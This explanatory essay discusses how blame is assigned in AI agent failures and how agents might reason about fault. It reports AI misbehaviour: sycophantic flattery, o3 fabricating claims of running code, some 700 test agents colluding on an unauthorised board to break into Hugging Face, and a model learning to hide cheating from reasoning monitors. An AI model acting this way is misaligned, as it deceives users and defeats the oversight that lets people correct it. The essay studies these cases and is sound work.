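Some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to review 289 failed runs and mark every step that contributed to the failure. The experts disagreed about the failing steps in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought they could start by writing code. A benchmark that accepts only the first expert's answer would mark a model wrong for agreeing with the second.

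When In and colleagues asked models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the experts' different views. This is encouraging, although a model that gives several answers also has more chances to match at least one expert. Formal measures of blame, such as Chockler and Halpern's, avoid having to choose a single agent to blame by giving several agents some responsibility each.

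Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the more basic objection that nobody can tell from a finished record alone whether something caused a failure or merely occurred alongside it. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, they found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived through responses from online services. That figure alone is not a reason to blame the services, because 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjusting for other differences, Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not show that services were any more dangerous than local files.

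The remedy is to go back to the middle of a run, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. Engineers can often do this with software, whereas no court can rerun Ben's morning with a working alarm clock. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one with a correct copy of the program, and 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs. The difference shows how much the state of the program contributed to the later failures.

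Reruns can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a system in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. In one version of the test, the five copies always agreed with one another, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have noticed nothing wrong. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states did not include the system's place in its sequence of random numbers. Once they restored that too, all 24 matched the original run.

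### What models encode and what they answer

A model's stated verdict can also leave out information the model has. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to find the failing step from the internal activity of seven small models. One of these, Qwen 7B, named the right step in at most 14% of short runs, however the researchers asked, while the probe found the step in 48%.

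Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap", but "won't" suggests a reluctance that they did not test for. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on runs with the correct step marked, while the model was not. They have better evidence from a second experiment, in which they identified parts of the model that attend to the failing step and connected them to the parts that write the answer. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy to 30%, so the model already contained at least some usable information about the failing step. It is unknown whether the same is true of much larger models, such as Claude Opus 5.

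### Judging people

If Ben asks a chatbot whether he was wrong to stay in bed when he had promised to check the pump, he will probably get a kinder answer than his neighbours would give. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of 11 models with those of people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. Some of the cases came from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by the forum's readers, and the models sided with the writer in about half of them.

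Forum readers can be mistaken. Both they and the models get only one side of the story, so missing information does not explain the difference. In ELEPHANT, another 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues gave models the same conflicts described from each side in turn. In 48% of cases, the models told both the wrongdoer and the person wronged that they were not at fault. A model might tell Ben that he was exhausted and tell Ann that a promise is a promise. Either could be a good reason, but if the verdict depends on who is asking, neither is likely to have decided it.

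These verdicts affect how willing people say they are to repair a relationship after a conflict. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a response from an AI model. Those who read a flattering response were 28% less willing to repair the relationship than those who read a less flattering one. In another experiment, people chatted with a model about a real conflict of their own, and flattery lowered their willingness by 10% and left them more convinced that they had been right. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, so we don't know how many would actually have apologised.

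Flattering responses mentioned the other person less often and gave less consideration to that person's point of view. This may be part of the explanation, since it is hard to feel remorse towards someone you are not thinking about. Fricker thought that blame brings the two sides' views closer together, and a chatbot that tells all its users they were not at fault is likely to push those views further apart. Participants nevertheless rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its models to please users therefore has a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

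A model that reaches the same verdict as most people may have weighed things differently. Allen Nie and colleagues tested this in 2023 with stories from 24 cognitive science papers. The stories varied factors such as whether the person meant to cause harm and whether they could have avoided it. Among the models tested, all now out of date, the newer ones agreed with people more often overall but still gave these factors quite different weights than people did.

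### A system's own mistakes

A perfectly rational agent would judge a mistake the same way no matter who made it. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the statement in a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory.

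Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but explicitly rejected it 87% of the time when it also appeared as a memory. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53% to 93%. The best label produced a statistically significant increase, of 23 to 93 percentage points, in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and problem type. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, and most of these models are more than a year old.

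This resembles the human habit of noticing other people's faults before one's own, but it probably has a different cause. The models could do the arithmetic, and often reached the right answer without mentioning that an earlier step had been wrong. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they were protecting themselves. Repeating the statement also drew attention to it. In the model Chen and colleagues examined, putting the statement in brackets or tags that did not attribute it to anyone produced part of the effect, and the label accounted for the rest.

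An agent can correct a mistake silently if nobody else has relied on it. But if a second agent has already used the 96 in a calculation, that agent needs to know the number was wrong.

Models can also accept blame they do not deserve. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues asked several models factual questions and then challenged the answers by asking whether the models were sure. Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Users can learn almost nothing from such an admission, because the model would have made it either way.

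AI systems also sometimes defend false claims instead of admitting fault. In 2025 the research group Transluce examined an early version of OpenAI's model o3, which often claimed to have run computer code when it could not. When users questioned this, it made up further details to defend the claim, in one case saying that it had run the code on a laptop outside the chat. A person who said this would be lying to avoid blame. It is less clear whether o3 was doing the same, since it may simply have produced the sort of explanation that a human programmer would give.

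The best check on such accounts is a record of what the system did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying the incident. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

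METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. It inferred this from both what the agents wrote and what they did, and their writing may not reveal their actual motives. At least one agent described another agent's uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Its reasoning deserves more trust than most because it then acted consistently with that judgment.

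## How should an AI agent be designed to reason about fault?

An AI agent that works with people and other agents sometimes has to work out who made a mistake, including when it made the mistake itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think developers will clearly have to give such agents a way to evaluate moral responsibility. This could be useful even if the agent never blamed anybody, because an agent that can tell which actions it would be to blame for can avoid them. But people disagree about whether an AI system can be to blame or whether the fault always lies with those who build and use it.

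### Can a machine be to blame?

Christian List, who developed the theory of group agents with Pettit, argued in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) that AI systems raise much the same questions as companies. Both can represent the world and act to achieve goals. A floor-cleaning robot poses no new kind of risk, but a driverless car makes high-stakes decisions in places its makers do not control. List sees no reason in principle why a future AI system could not be a moral agent with enough knowledge and control to be responsible for its actions. He suggests that such a system have assets or insurance, so that it or its legal representatives can pay fines and compensation.

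Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask whether it would also make sense to blame such systems. They argue as follows:

1. The practice of blame has several valuable functions.
2. If it would still serve enough of them when aimed at a new kind of target, we have some reason to extend it to that target, though other reasons may outweigh this one.
3. Blaming AI systems would serve enough of them.
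4. So we have some reason to blame AI systems.

Altehenger and Menges devote most of their argument to the third step. They set retribution aside because they doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself, and doubt that blame could harm a system that probably feels nothing. Blame could change a system's behaviour if the system learned from it, or passed it on to someone who could reprogram the system.

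The other functions need no response from the system. If a self-driving car puts speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, people can protest its priorities, show one another that they care about safety, and discuss what is wrong with driving like that, just as they discuss the wrongs of slaveholders who are long dead. They can also change their relationship with a system. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI butler that begins to neglect the staff plan to hunt for bargains online. Its owners stop relying on it, which Scanlon would count as blaming it.

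Altehenger and Menges do not claim that AI systems are blameworthy. It is normally unfair to blame someone who is not blameworthy, and they think this is because blame hurts. If blame does not hurt an AI system, one of the main objections to blaming it disappears.

This shows that blaming a car might do some good, but not that it would do more good than the alternatives. Pedestrians could instead protest against the company that made the car, which could then change every car it had sold. People also stop relying on a faulty boiler without blaming it. Altehenger and Menges could answer that a boiler has no priorities to object to. That is a good reason to criticise the car's priorities, but people can do that while holding only the company to account.

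### The people behind the machine

A common worry is that blaming machines lets their makers escape blame. Altehenger and Menges accept that this can be a reason not to blame machines, but reply that sometimes nobody else is to blame, and sometimes an immediate response matters more. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, a bystander may want to support the other customers immediately, while the robot's designers are absent. But she could do this without blaming the robot, by condemning what it did and then complaining to the company.

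Cases in which nobody else is to blame are called *responsibility gaps*, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully predict or control what it will do, so it may be unfair to blame them for it, yet the machine does not seem responsible either. But a company that releases an unpredictable system has still chosen to release it, so we can ask what it knew about the risks and what it would have cost to reduce them. If it took every reasonable precaution and the benefits justified the remaining risk, then it may be true that nobody was at fault, as when a careful surgeon loses a patient. The victims may still need compensation, which they can receive without anyone being found at fault.

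M. C. Elish described a different danger in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and she thinks the human operator nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame in a similar way, despite having had little control over the system. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Investigators concluded that the backup driver had been looking at her phone. They also found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and they criticised Uber's safety procedures. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

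The driver was probably at fault, but that didn't make Uber any less so. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, degrees of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, so finding a machine or its operator responsible doesn't reduce anyone else's responsibility. But people may stop looking once they have found someone to blame. An AI agent investigating a failure should therefore keep looking for others at fault after it finds the first.

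### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to own its mistakes and learn from them, but without excessive anxiety or self-reproach.

Anthropic also lists factors that should affect how much weight Claude gives to a possible harm. Several resemble parts of the formulas for blame, such as how likely the harm is, how much difference Claude's help would make, and whether someone deceived Claude. Two others have no counterpart in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. First, Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is told to do. A financial adviser who moves clients' money into bad investments unasked is similarly more to blame than one who does so on their instructions. Second, Anthropic generally considers harm done directly worse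 than harm done through another person's free choice. For example, a locksmith who burgles a house is more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

Probability explains part of the locksmith example, since most people who take such a class never burgle anyone. But suppose the teacher was certain that one pupil would burgle a house if she taught him and not otherwise, and that she could easily have turned him away. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, she would be as blameworthy for the burglary as if she had broken in herself. Most people would probably still blame the burglar more. Whether they are right depends on how far we must answer for what others freely do, which is largely a value judgment.

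OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes three ways an assistant can do harm. It may pursue the wrong goal, such as deleting all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. It may understand the task but carry it out badly, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Or it may do harm by following instructions. OpenAI wants its models to reduce the first two risks by asking questions, expressing uncertainty, limiting side effects and taking extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. Users and developers cannot override the spec's most basic rules, which cover things like direct physical harm to people. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

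OpenAI and Anthropic differ about how much moral judgment to leave to their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command, from OpenAI down to developers and then users. If a model does harm by following permitted instructions, tracing the fault therefore leads back to whoever gave or permitted them. Anthropic relies more on Claude's own judgment, although for now it wants Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical views. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as intended.

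### Blameless reviews

An agent that takes responsibility for its mistakes has to report them, but people who expect punishment often don't report theirs. American aviation addresses this problem by separating findings of fault from penalties. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots about safety problems, including their own errors. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the regulator can still find that he broke a rule, but it usually won't fine him or suspend his licence. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

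Software companies such as Google and Etsy hold "blameless" reviews after a failure. Reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had, then ask why the mistake made sense at the time. This is a useful way to run a meeting, but the assumption is sometimes false, and a perfectly rational reviewer could act on it without believing it.

A simple example shows why such schemes might work on self-interested agents. Suppose Ann fines Ben 2 whenever he cracks a seal, and has a one-in-four chance of finding out if he keeps quiet. He will then report a crack only if the penalty for hiding it is at least 8, since 0.25 × 8 = 2. If she drops the fine for cracks he reports, any penalty for hiding them is enough to make him report them, but he has less reason to be careful with the seals.

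Denmark passed a similar law for air traffic controllers in 2001. It protected those who reported incidents from punishment and penalised those who failed to report them. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law did both at once, we can't tell how much the protection contributed. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer. In a 1996 study of eight hospital nursing teams, Amy Edmondson found that teams with more open leaders recorded more medication errors, probably because the nurses were more willing to mention them. The evidence from software companies is mostly surveys and engineers' own accounts.

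Training can also teach an AI model to hide its mistakes. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing the plans down. Another OpenAI team tried something closer to a blameless review in "Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions" (2025). After each answer, a version of GPT-5 reported whether it had broken any instructions. The team rewarded this report only for honesty, and its contents did not affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke violations, the model broke an instruction without reporting it 4.4% of the time on average.

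This is a good reason to keep confessions separate from penalties. But developers will still want to correct the faults that confessions reveal, and an agent that wanted to stay as it was would have a reason to hide them even if nobody called the correction a punishment.

### Causes first

Accident investigators often separate cause from fault. Under international rules, the purpose of investigating an air accident is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. American law also bars people from using the national safety board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

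An AI agent could work in the same order, first recording what happened and which events made a difference, and only then asking whether anyone should have acted differently. Others could check the record, sometimes by rerunning the task, without accepting the agent's judgment about fault. The record would still be useful if nobody was at fault. This order also guards against people's tendency, which Alicke found, to exaggerate how much someone they dislike caused an accident.

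The objection is that no list of causes is completely neutral. If Ben misses a check on the pump, the agent will probably list this as a cause of the breakdown. It will not list that the mayor didn't check it either, because nobody expected her to. The list therefore already includes a judgment about who was supposed to do what. To address this, the agent can record the expectation too. "Ben was due to check the pump and did not" leaves open whether he had an excuse, such as being in hospital. The case for this design is mainly the argument that people with very different values all need to know what happened.

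### Beliefs and costs

Suppose an AI agent decides when Ann and Ben should check their pump. Ben tells it that he has fitted a new valve, so it cancels his next check, and the pump fails. If he had been telling the truth, cancelling would have raised the chance of a failure by only 0.05. But the order book shows that he never bought a valve, and anyone who had read it would have put the increase at 0.4. The check would have cost Ben 3, which the agent counts as a cost of its own. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, in which a larger N means that cost is less of an excuse, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is:

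| | N = 10 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Believing Ben** | 0.035 | 0.0125 |
| **Having read the order book** | 0.28 | 0.1 |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, although everyone agrees about what happened. If the agent gives Ann only one figure, she can't tell which assumptions she is accepting. She can object to the beliefs or the value of N behind the figure if the agent states them too.

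The agent should not judge itself only by what it believed at the time, or it could excuse itself by being overconfident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's paper gives the example of a driver who has had several beers and thinks an accident is unlikely. With software, people can check a log to see which documents the agent had opened before it acted, so they don't have to rely on its later explanation.

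Numbers like these can look more precise than they are, and someone who has just quarrelled with a friend is unlikely to want a table. The agent can state its assumptions in words instead. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic thinks Claude need not say that nothing could have been done, but could point out that hindsight makes clear what was not clear at the time. This rightly judges the owner by what they could have known. If a vet had warned them, though, the remark would be misleading, and Anthropic also rules out deceiving people through selective emphasis.

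People need to know the assumptions behind a verdict to evaluate it, whatever their values. But the developer also has to decide how much the agent should have read and how far the burden of a check excuses skipping it. Those decisions are partly value judgments, and the developer should at least make them openly.

### Apologies

After the pump fails, the agent could tell Ann that it cancelled the check without looking at the order book, that it should have looked, and that it has asked a mechanic to come on Tuesday. It would be admitting what it did and that it was at fault, and starting the repair. It could also say that it feels terrible.

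There are good reasons for an AI agent not to express remorse. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, apologies were informative only if they reduced the apologizer's payoff enough or were hard enough to fake, whereas a language model can express remorse with almost no effort, even for mistakes it never made. If it feels nothing, its claim to feel remorse is also false. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness, so for now a confident claim to feel guilt, or to feel nothing, would go beyond the evidence.

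On the other hand, people who have been hurt often want some sign that the wrongdoer minds, and a bare list of errors may sound indifferent. Saying "sorry" is also ordinary politeness, and few people would take it as a report of inner suffering. If an agent should be honest, there is a strong argument against having it describe guilt in detail. Beyond that, how warm its apology should be depends on how much one values comforting people and on who is asking.

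An AI agent should be more careful about promising not to repeat a mistake than about apologizing for it. Many agents keep no memory of one task when they start the next, so they may break such a promise unless somebody changes their instructions, training or permissions. The agent should therefore report the mistake to someone who can make the change. Ann can then test the changed agent on the same case before trusting it again, which would be difficult with Ben.

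### Punish or report?

Designers could also give an agent that can judge fault the power to fine people, lock their accounts or call the police. The agent would act faster than a court, and others might behave better if they were certain it would carry out its threats.

The first problem is accuracy. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 conversations, and the user is committing fraud in 10 of them. If the agent detects 90% of the frauds and wrongly suspects 1% of the honest users, it will catch 9 frauds but also suspect about 100 honest people, so more than nine in ten of its suspicions will be wrong. Locking every suspected account would be unjust, and if thousands of copies of the agent have the same fault, they will all make the same mistakes.

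A report does much less harm than a sanction if it goes to the right person, someone who can investigate. An email to a newspaper can ruin someone's reputation before anybody has checked the claim, so it amounts to a sanction. In January 2026 Anthropic wanted Claude to tell the people it works for about dangerous behaviour by itself or other AI systems. But for the time being, Anthropic wanted Claude to rule out unauthorised reports of human misconduct to outsiders, because it did not yet trust Claude's judgment enough. OpenAI likewise does not want its models to appoint themselves enforcers of law or morality.

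It is harder to forbid every response that disadvantages someone. If another company's agent takes payment and never delivers, an agent that has to keep trading with it will lose its user's money, so it should be able to stop and explain why. The other agent then loses future business but is no worse off than if the two had never met, and in the repeated games such withdrawal can often sustain cooperation. Fining the other agent or damaging its systems would go further, and could start a round of retaliation between machines before any person noticed.

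The argument from accuracy will weaken if AI systems become better judges. Even then, people may reasonably object to being punished by institutions they can't vote out or appeal against. This objection is a value judgment, so better software would not refute it. The objection does allow an agent to carry out penalties that an accountable institution has decided on, such as sending parking fines under a city's rules, as long as the driver can appeal to a person.

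### Someone to answer for it

List's proposal to back AI systems with money would make sure that victims were paid, but it might not make the systems safer. Suppose a company gives its agent a fund of 100 and owes nothing beyond that. If the agent might do damage worth 1,000, the company stands to lose only a tenth of that amount, so it has too little reason to prevent the damage. The fund deters carelessness only if the company has to keep refilling it, or if insurers charge more for dangerous agents.

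There is a strong argument for keeping a named person or company answerable for each agent, whether or not the agent is also at fault. Someone has to be able to explain what went wrong, pay for the damage and change the system, and an agent can't reliably do all three. But naming someone can make things worse if they don't have time to check the agent's decisions. An employee who approves 500 decisions a day, with a few seconds for each, is mostly there to take the blame.

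The person named should have the authority to stop the agent, enough information to know when to stop it, and enough time to act. If the company does not provide these, its directors should answer for the agent themselves. What answering for an agent should involve depends partly on values. Making someone explain a failure and compensate the victims is easier to justify than punishing her, since she may owe an explanation and compensation even if she did nothing wrong.
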